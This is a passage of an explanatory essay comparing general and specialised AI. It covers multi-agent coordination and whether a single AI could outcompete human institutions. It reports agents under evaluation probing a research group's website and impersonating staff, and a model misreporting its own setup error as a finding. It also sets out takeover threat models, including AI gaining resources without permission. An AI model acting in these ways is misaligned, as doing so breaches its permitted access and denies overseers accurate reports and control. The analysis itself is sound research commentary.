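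The financial crisis of 2007–2009 briefly created a similar shortage of finance in rich countries. Venkat Kuppuswamy and Villalonga found that diversified American companies gained value relative to single-industry ones during the crisis. They could borrow more, and their head offices became better at directing money to the divisions that could use it best.

Hund and colleagues found the same rise with both the standard method and their own. But over a longer period, the standard method shows diversified companies at their most valuable around 1999 and 2000, when almost any company could raise money. Hund and colleagues' method shows them at their least valuable in those years and at their most valuable during the crisis, which makes more sense if internal finance is the main benefit of diversification.

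The consultancy BCG and a German business school found that the discount on diversified companies shrank from 2005 to 2009 and then returned. In a later study of 740 large companies from 2010 to 2023, BCG reported that narrowing a company's range of businesses could be an effective way to raise its value. Judging by BCG's summaries, neither study accounts for company size and age. Companies also choose whether to narrow their range, just as they choose whether to diversify.

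Some of the world's most valuable companies are very broad. The asset manager Research Affiliates describes Amazon, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft as conglomerates with businesses ranging from cloud computing to health care, and calculates that the four made up about 20% of the US market for large-company stocks. Competition has not removed generalists, contrary to what a simple argument from markets would predict. But each of these companies first dominated one field and used the profits to enter others, so their success is weak evidence that breadth makes companies successful.

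### From market value to peak performance

A share price depends on how much profit investors expect and what return they require for waiting and taking risks. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year indefinitely. If investors require a return of 8% from one and 9% from the other, the first is worth $125 million and the second $111 million, which is 11% less even though their profits are the same. Graham and colleagues cite research by Owen Lamont and Christopher Polk in which higher required returns accounted for about a third of the diversification discount.

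The share price also reflects the whole company. A company could run the best medical-device business in the world, and its shares would still trade at a discount if it also ran a bad supermarket chain. The two businesses usually employ different people. The engineers who design the devices are specialists whoever owns the company, and the divisions share mostly money, senior managers and a name. The discount is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of managing many specialists together than of the drawbacks of having one worker or machine learn many tasks.

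Finally, studies usually compare diversified companies with the median single-industry company. A diversified company that matched the median in all of its industries could have no discount and still trail the leading specialist in every one.

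## One general model copied and specialised

A diversified company has to hire and train different people for each of its businesses. The owner of an AI model can make as many copies as the available hardware can run, then adapt each copy to one job. Together the copies would cover many jobs, and each could do its own job as well as a specialist.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument about ems, computer models that reproduce the connections of a particular human brain. "Train an em to do some job and copy it a million times," he suggests in *The Age of Em*. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he predicted that most ems would descend from a few hundred unusually productive people.

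In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to companies staffed by AIs. If a company's best engineer is an AI, he writes, "you can copy it a stupid number of times". Because the cost of training is spread over all the copies, it makes sense to give them far deeper expertise than a person could acquire. If training a model to audit accounts costs $10 million, the cost per auditor is $1 million with ten copies and $10 with a million. Patel expects smaller, highly specialised copies, and a central model that keeps absorbing what they learn. He is describing future AIs that can do almost anything a human can, and is only 25% sure that his account is roughly right.

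The argument from copying is compatible with a possible tradeoff between general and specialist performance. A copy adapted to auditing is a specialist, and it may be worse than its parent at everything else. But once a good generalist exists, copying it reduces the resources needed to make a specialist.

### Ways to adapt a copy

The method that needs the fewest resources leaves the model unchanged and puts instructions, documents and worked examples into its prompt. The same copy can then switch between auditing and translating. Researchers used this method to get GPT-4 to beat Med-PaLM 2 on medical exams. But the material takes up room in the prompt and has no lasting effect on the model.

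Full finetuning can change every parameter, so a developer with 100 specialists has to store 100 complete models. A low-rank adapter needs much less storage. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter leaves that matrix unchanged and adds two thin matrices with 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original. One thin matrix reduces the 4,096 inputs to eight numbers, and the other expands those eight into 4,096 corrections to the layer's output. With such an adapter on every large matrix, a developer could store 100 specialists in about 1.4 times the space of one model.

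To achieve this saving, the method restricts every correction to a mixture of the same eight patterns. It is based on the hypothesis that finetuning needs only simple changes of this kind (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026).

In distillation, a teacher model trains a student model, which is often smaller and so takes less compute to run. The teacher can supply probabilities for the next word, such as 60% for "doctor" and 30% for "nurse". These contain more information than ordinary training text, which shows only the word that came next. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher corrects it, so the student learns from its own mistakes.

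Mixture-of-experts models divide labour within one network. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 groups of parameters, called experts, in each mixture-of-experts layer. For every token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

### What a copy gains

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares two specialists with their shared parent, the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. Both specialists are copies of Olmo 3 trained further with reinforcement learning, one only on mathematics and the other only on programming. Yang and colleagues also combined the two specialists into a single model of the same size. The table shows the models' average results on five mathematics tests and two programming tests.

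| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 26% | 45% |
| Mathematics specialist | 57% | 67% |
| Programming specialist | 44% | 78% |
| Combined model | 55% | 76% |

Both specialists scored higher in both subjects than the general model they were copied from. That model had only been pretrained, so training on either subject may have taught it to reason at length. Still, in each subject, the model trained on it scored more than ten points higher than the other specialist.

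To build the combined model, Yang and colleagues recorded the inputs that each layer of a specialist received as it processed its own answers. They then calculated the parameters that came closest to reproducing both specialists' outputs on those inputs, without further training. The combined model scored about two points below each specialist in that specialist's subject. They ran it at a higher numerical precision than the specialists, which can shift scores slightly, but the loss from combining them was clearly small, so a user who wanted both skills would gain little by keeping both specialists.

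Developers now train specialists partly to teach a generalist. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), five specialists were made from one vision-language model. Each did best in its own domain and trailed in the others, and all five then served as teachers for a single student, the final model. *IronLLM* (2026) describes the same procedure for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which performs nearly as well as its specialist teachers in each domain. This procedure is a simple version of the merging that Patel imagines.

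### What a copy forgets

Finetuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The parent model still exists, so the population loses no abilities. But a copy finetuned for auditing may be a poor auditor if it can no longer write a clear letter.

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small language model trained with adapters had less to forget because it had learned less, though adapters are often said to reduce forgetting because they change so little. The model learned several tasks in turn. Full finetuning reduced its accuracy on earlier tasks by 19.9 points on average, while adapters reduced it by 0.6. The fully finetuned model still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% to 59.5%.

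*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares full finetuning with adapters when both learn equally well. On a medical exam, full finetuning taught a model 191 answers that it had previously got wrong and made it forget 264 that it had got right. With adapters, it learned 193 and forgot 286. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar forgetting with both methods. It suggests that adapters may help more when the new task is further from what the model already does, as it was in an earlier study of code and mathematics. Adapters take less storage, but they don't reliably let a copy specialise without forgetting.

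### How long a variant stays ahead

OpenAI made several programming variants of its general models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) compares one of these variants with the general models before and after it.

| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.3-Codex (programming) | GPT-5.4 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Real software problems | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
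| Investment-bank spreadsheets | 68.4% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Financial research | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The programming variant was far better than GPT-5.2 at command-line tasks and 5.5 points worse at financial research. Forgetting could explain the lower financial score, but the two models may also differ in other ways. GPT-5.4 beat the variant on every shared test except the command-line tasks, where it came within about two points. OpenAI says it built the variant's programming skills into GPT-5.4, so the general model caught up within one version partly because it included the specialist's training.

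In July 2026 OpenAI shut down its older, short-lived programming versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it recommends general GPT-5.6 models instead. In *Deprecations*, it promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a general model, but only three for a specialised variant.

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI's specialised model has so far outscored its general ones. At its launch in April 2026, the life-science model GPT-Rosalind scored 0.751 on a bioinformatics test and GPT-5.4 scored 0.732, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. After GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI trained a new Rosalind from it. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports that an updated Rosalind passed 36.1% of a harder set of research tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI designed those tasks to measure and improve Rosalind, so they may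 favour it.

OpenAI also has a reason unrelated to capacity for keeping Rosalind separate. According to the company's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the model answers advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 refuses, and only approved organisations can use it. Some of Rosalind's lead could come from refusing less often.

Most customers may no longer need a variant of their own. OpenAI is closing the service that let them finetune its models, and existing users won't be able to start new training after January 6, 2027. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* claims that most companies now get better results by improving prompts, search and tools, while a few makers of programming software, such as Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever. Arize has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for the first approach. But the claim fits the evidence that a strong general model with good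 instructions is often enough, and that extra training is worthwhile mainly for companies with a lot of work of one kind.

### Whether routed experts divide the work by subject

The evidence does not clearly show that each expert in a mixture-of-experts model handles one subject, so the model can't simply be described as a collection of specialists with a router that chooses among them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine fields and recorded which experts three models used most in each. For a typical pair of fields, about 87% of the experts in either field's most-used group were in both groups. The same small "standing committee" of experts did most of the processing in every field, while experts outside it handled more of the subject knowledge. But by default, Wang and colleagues recorded expert use only at the last token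 of each question. Multiple-choice questions in different fields often end in the same words, so this may exaggerate the overlap.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for the text features that best predict when the router will choose a given expert. They took 20 features per expert and sorted them all by meaning into about 50 groups. Each expert's features fell into about 11 groups, compared with one for an expert in a single subject and about 17 for features picked at random. One possible reason is that two topics that rarely occur together, such as plumbing and poetry, can share an expert without interfering with each other.

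Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons, or small units, that make up each expert. In six models, they picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Each domain's neurons were spread over many mixed experts, but some experts held more than an even share, and the router tended to send those experts more text from that domain.

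So the models do divide some of their work by subject, but most of the divisions between subjects fall within individual experts. A developer therefore can't simply remove the "law expert" and sell it separately. Much of the network is also used for every subject, which is another reason to doubt that each new task needs its own share of the parameters.

### Copies with the same blind spots

Colleagues with different backgrounds tend to make different mistakes, which is partly why it helps to have a second person check the work. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. Three such reviewers would all miss the same error only once in a thousand cases if their mistakes were unrelated, but still once in ten if they were copies that failed on exactly the same errors. NVIDIA's olympiad system ran into this problem when all three of its models approved the same invalid proof.

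Copies can also do worse as a group when they all make the same sensible choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an example with nine agents that each have to send a job to one of two services. Service A can complete six jobs and service B two, for a total of eight. The agents have identical prompts and can't see each other's choices. If they all learn that A is working and choose it, they complete only six jobs and B goes unused. If each agent instead chose at random, with an 81% probability of picking A, they would complete 7.3 jobs on average.

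Specialising the copies would reduce these problems, because different training or instructions make the copies less alike. But specialised copies of the same model still share most of what it learned, including its errors.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Copies also have to coordinate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

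The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated only 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, and discharged everyone else would spend an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to put first.

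Teams put much less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 with two weaker models. Capability doesn't explain the pattern, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, in a second task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

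The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer worked on its own module, and teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker in the news task.

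Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

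### Agents that serve different people

The nine agents in that study all worked for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined agents that each served a different person but shared something scarce. In one setting, researchers' agents drew on the same computing budget; in another, programmers' agents competed to get their changes into a shared program before a deadline; and in a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result.

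| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

Larger teams often had more idle members. In the computing task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% in teams of 4 to 25% in teams of 16.

Patel predicts that copies will exchange their internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Today's agents mostly send each other text, and they don't always read it in time. In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67% of cases.

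Simple rules helped a lot. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with Opus 5 and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, it honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% when they changed nothing. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%. The single agent managed 84% without those instructions. With a lead agent that ranked jobs by value, small and medium-sized teams also outperformed the single agent in the computing task.

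Teams also have advantages. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. They also cite research in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Copying therefore helps most when agents can work on parts of a job separately and someone has the authority to check the result. A company that owns all the copies can appoint a lead and set the rules, but agents that belong to different people may have no lead or rules.

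## One AI against specialised human institutions

Patel imagines a company with a single owner, staffed entirely by copies of AI models. If such a company could do the work of hospitals, banks and law firms better than they do, its owner, or the AI itself, might become more powerful than any institution today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let whoever holds it take over the world. Some people think specialisation rules this out.

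### The argument from specialisation

In steps, the argument is:

1. A system that does many kinds of work does each of them worse than a specialist.
2. Institutions compete on how well they do the work of their own field.
3. So a single broad AI would lose to the specialists in every field.
4. An AI that loses in every field can't gain decisive power.

Even if specialising generally improves performance, existing specialised institutions may not outperform a broad AI. Learning law may well make a large model slightly worse at diagnosis than an equally large model that learned only medicine, but the broad model could still diagnose better than a hospital's doctors. Institutions also compete on price. A law firm that does slightly better work at $500 an hour could lose most of its clients to an AI that charges $5.

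The best-known sceptics about a single dominant AI rely mostly on other arguments. One of them, Hanson, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson argued that useful ability is mostly a huge stock of separate methods and facts, which many people build up in small pieces. A firm that designs a better engine still buys its steel and software from others, and its rivals soon learn how the engine works. Hanson expected AI to improve in the same way, with many teams each contributing a little and trading the results.

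Suppose 1,000 teams each find one improvement a month, and each learns about 90% of the others' improvements. Every team then gains about 900 improvements a month, while a team that cut itself off would gain only one. A team that hid its own work but used everyone else's would gain only about one more per month than its rivals. To outgrow all the others, a single team would have to find improvements hundreds of times as fast as a typical rival and keep them secret.

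In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes a possible world of many AI systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Developers build services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document, within a limited time and budget. Some of the services do AI research, so progress can accelerate without any one system redesigning itself. Drexler notes that a service with a narrow job may still need broad knowledge of the world, as a translator does. If an AI agent later tried to seize power, it would face people who already had services as capable as it was.

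Developers have since partly moved away from this picture. The leading AI products are general agents that can work for hours on whatever a customer asks, although each customer still gives them a bounded job.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have AI tools for short-term tasks, not with unaided people. They expect extra processing power to help less with longer-term plans, because the world is too unpredictable. They consider chess a poor guide because its rules never change and both players can see the whole board. They present these claims as more likely true than false.

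Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue against treating it as a separate species. They distinguish capability from power, arguing that people became powerful mainly through their tools and that AI is another tool institutions can use. According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect people and organisations to keep control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. They don't extend this to superintelligent AI, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually describe it, so their account offers little reassurance to someone who thinks the concept makes sense.

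### The argument that one AI could win

Yudkowsky's main evidence in the 2008 debate was the human brain. It is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He inferred that a modest improvement in general ability can matter more than a large stock of specialised parts. For example, people build much bigger dams than beavers do, despite having no instinct for it.

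He also doubted that AI teams would trade what their systems had learned, because knowledge inside one design is hard to transfer to another. An AI that improved its own design would keep the gains, and each gain would help it find the next. Hanson replied that common standards would develop and that systems able to share would beat isolated ones.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone to play Go better than any human. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had a simple design and used no outside knowledge of the game. Hanson answered that one board game is weak evidence about work that needs many different skills. The success of foundation models since then partly supports each of them. One fairly simple design learned a vast range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view of general ability, but it learned them from an enormous stock of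 human writing, and several companies built comparable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that October that a new Google model had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of many benchmarks, just behind two other models that shared first place.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves relative to how far behind the followers are. In past technological races, followers were typically a few months to a few years behind. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best models anyone can download are six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If capability, on some scale, doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 64 times as capable.

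Bostrom also argues that an AI that was good enough at improving AI could use that one skill to acquire the rest, so it would not have to master every field separately. A large company wastes effort because its staff have interests of their own, whereas the parts of an AI system could all have the same goal.

Recent versions of the argument rely more on copying. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a company runs 200,000 copies of one model, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently capable AI could gain resources without anyone's permission by making money online and paying people to act for it.

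Measurements support a more modest version of this claim. On equal budgets, a large general model usually scores at most a few points below a specialist, and a bigger budget can close that gap. Where a specialist is far ahead, as in chess, the general model can call it as a tool. The owner of the best general model could therefore come close to the best performance in many fields at once, and use the profits from one field to enter the next, as Amazon did.

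That would explain how one AI developer could become a very large company. To gain decisive power, the developer would also have to extend its lead faster than rivals could copy its methods. Whether that would happen depends on the speed of progress, which Hanson and Yudkowsky initially disagreed about, so evidence about breadth can't settle it.

### Institutions that use the same AI

If a hospital can rent the same model as its AI competitor, the model gives the competitor no advantage, and the hospital also has its surgeons, its patients' records and its reputation. Institutions have already begun to use AI in this way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI now partly automates its basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually draws an acceptable one on the first attempt.

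An institution that uses the same model may not get the same results, because its staff may leave out the model's good suggestions, as the physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial often did. An institution that makes people approve every step may also be slower and more expensive than a competitor that doesn't.

A less obvious problem arises if everyone rents AI from the same developer. Suppose a bank, its auditor and its regulator all leave most of their decisions to copies of one model. No institution has lost a competition, and each is still a specialist, but a flaw or hidden goal in the model would affect all three. The argument from specialisation doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to an AI that competes with the institutions from outside.

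### One agent or many copies

A million copies of an AI are a single competitor only if they act together. Today's agents often coordinate badly, especially when they serve different people. If that continues, a million copies with different employers would behave more like an industry than one agent, and Hanson's account of trade between many parties would apply to them. If the copies shared a goal and kept one another informed, they would form an organisation larger and more unified than any that people have run.

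Copies of an AI also need hardware, which limits how quickly one AI could staff a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power. If capacity kept growing at that rate, it would increase about a hundredfold in three years.

### Private records and legal standing

Many institutions have information that isn't on the web. For example, a small model with access to hospital records can beat much larger ones at predicting what will happen to patients. This information protects an institution only while it stays private. If hospitals give their records to an AI developer in return for a better service, the developer could learn from all of them at once, which no single hospital can do.

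The law also protects institutions, because an AI can't hold a medical licence, own a building or sign a contract in its own name. Someone with legal standing has to act for it, but that person may do very little. A clinic could keep its licence and its name while an AI made nearly all its decisions, so the law protects the institution more than it protects human control.

Legal barriers are weakest against an AI that ignores them. Epoch AI reports three incidents in October 2026 in which agents under evaluation by another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data. Epoch is a small institution that specialises in research, but its computer security kept them out, not its research skill.

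### The cost of passing work on

Institutions divide a job among specialists, who have to pass the work to one another. A consultant's letter may leave out something the family doctor needed to know, or an engineer may misunderstand what the client asked the sales team for. A generalist that does the whole job avoids these errors.

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. Ten specialists who each succeed at their own step 99% of the time would all succeed in 0.99¹⁰ = 90% of jobs. But they need nine handoffs, and if each handoff ruins 5% of jobs, only 0.95⁹ = 63% get through all nine. The team therefore finishes 0.90 × 0.63 = 57% of jobs. A generalist that is worse than the specialists at every step, succeeding 95% of the time, finishes 0.95¹⁰ = 60% because it needs no handoffs.

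| Who does the job | Success at each step | Handoffs | Loss at each handoff | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 95% | 0 | – | 60% |
| Ten specialists | 99% | 9 | 5% | 57% |
| Ten specialists | 99% | 9 | 2% | 75% |
| Three broader specialists | 98% | 2 | 5% | 74% |
| One generalist, with half its errors caught and fixed | 97.5% | 0 | – | 78% |

The ten specialists and the generalist tie when each handoff loses about 4.5% of jobs. That is close to the 4-point gap in skill because there are almost as many handoffs as steps. As a rough rule, dividing a long job among specialists works better if a handoff loses less than a specialist gains on a step.

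These numbers are invented, and real losses at handoffs vary widely. Institutions reduce them with checklists, shared records and meetings, or by giving each person several steps. In the table, three somewhat less skilled people who cover three or four steps each do nearly as well as ten specialists who rarely lose anything at a handoff. A handoff can also improve the work, because the next person may notice a mistake. A generalist that works alone lacks this check, and a copy of the same model reviewing its work may miss the same errors.

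A single AI may not avoid handoffs either. If it splits a job among specialised copies, the copies have to pass work to each other, and today's agents often miss one another's messages. The advantage in the first row applies only to a system that can hold the whole job in its working memory, and a very long job may not fit in one model's.

The argument from specialisation can fail even if a specialist is better at every task, because clients usually buy a finished job rather than separate tasks. This helps explain why general practitioners and small building firms survive among better-qualified specialists, and it also applies to AI.

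### Ten forecasters against ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs one of the few regular contests between a team of human experts and a team of AI systems. The human team is ten Pro Forecasters with excellent records on the site, and the AI team is the ten best of several hundred bots. Both teams give probabilities for events such as an election result or the price of petrol.

When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the Pros'. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots said 60% and the Pros said 63%, the bots would score −4.9.

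| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap too small to show that the Pros were really ahead. Two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in about 94% of such rounds. The bots would score −0.26 if they gave a probability of 49.9% to events that happened and the Pros gave 50%. The gap a year earlier was equivalent to the bots giving about 41% when the Pros gave 50%.

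Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen forecasting as a test of their view. They predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, particularly when those people worked in teams. A tie is consistent with that prediction, but AI has improved so rapidly that the next few rounds will be a much harder test.

The human side had some features of an institution. In the spring round, according to Metaculus, the Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while each bot had an hour and a half. Metaculus then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Individually, the Pros were still better in the summer round, when four of the ten beat every bot. The bots may have gained more from pooling because they worked separately, which would make their errors less alike than those of people who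 had already discussed their forecasts.

For the same reason, the bot team was not a single AI. Different people built the bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding more AI systems didn't help by itself. But nearly all the best bots relied on general models. In a survey after the spring round, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who replied all used versions of GPT-5. The specialised part of their bots was the harness, which searched the news and combined several forecasts. Such harnesses have become more valuable. The best bot with a single plain prompt fell from second of 96 in mid-2025 to 18th of 173.

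The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, says in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it says that no language model has equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does, and cites the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, which has since disappeared in the 2026 rounds.

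Good Judgment is a specialised human institution, but the tournament tests only part of what it sells. Metaculus writes the questions, makes sure each will have a clear answer, and asks mostly about the next few months. A company that hires forecasters often doesn't know which question to ask. An intelligence agency also collects secret information, and a bank has to risk money on its forecasts. The tie shows that general models with a good harness can match an expert team at estimating probabilities from mostly public information, but not that they could replace the organisation around the team.

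### Whole jobs at a research group

Epoch AI's test is closer to ordinary institutional work. In October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Graders used a list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

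Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failed task, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The setup mistake carried through every later step, as in the ten-step job, and no colleague was there to question it.

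In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models also failed to meet the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A model can easily average 82% without finishing any tasks. If a task had ten separate requirements and a model met each 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They did better on narrower work, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

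This is good evidence that Epoch still needs its staff, but weaker evidence about whether it would survive a competitor that used AI for everything. Epoch's employees chose the tasks and set the standard, and readers might accept slightly worse reports that came out ten times as often. The test also included no specialised AI, and a model trained only to do research might have failed in the same ways, so we can't conclude that the models failed because they were generalists.

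The models do worse on freelance work, where the standard is more neutral. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare one general system's work with that of a different specialist on every project, and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the index came out eight months earlier, though better harnesses explain some of the rise.

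A freelance project ends when the client accepts the file, but an institution also has to find clients, settle disputes and take responsibility when something goes wrong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he notes that most jobs involve many other tasks besides using a computer. Even if an AI drafted every document in a hospital better than the staff, the hospital would still need people to examine patients, calm their families and answer to the coroner.
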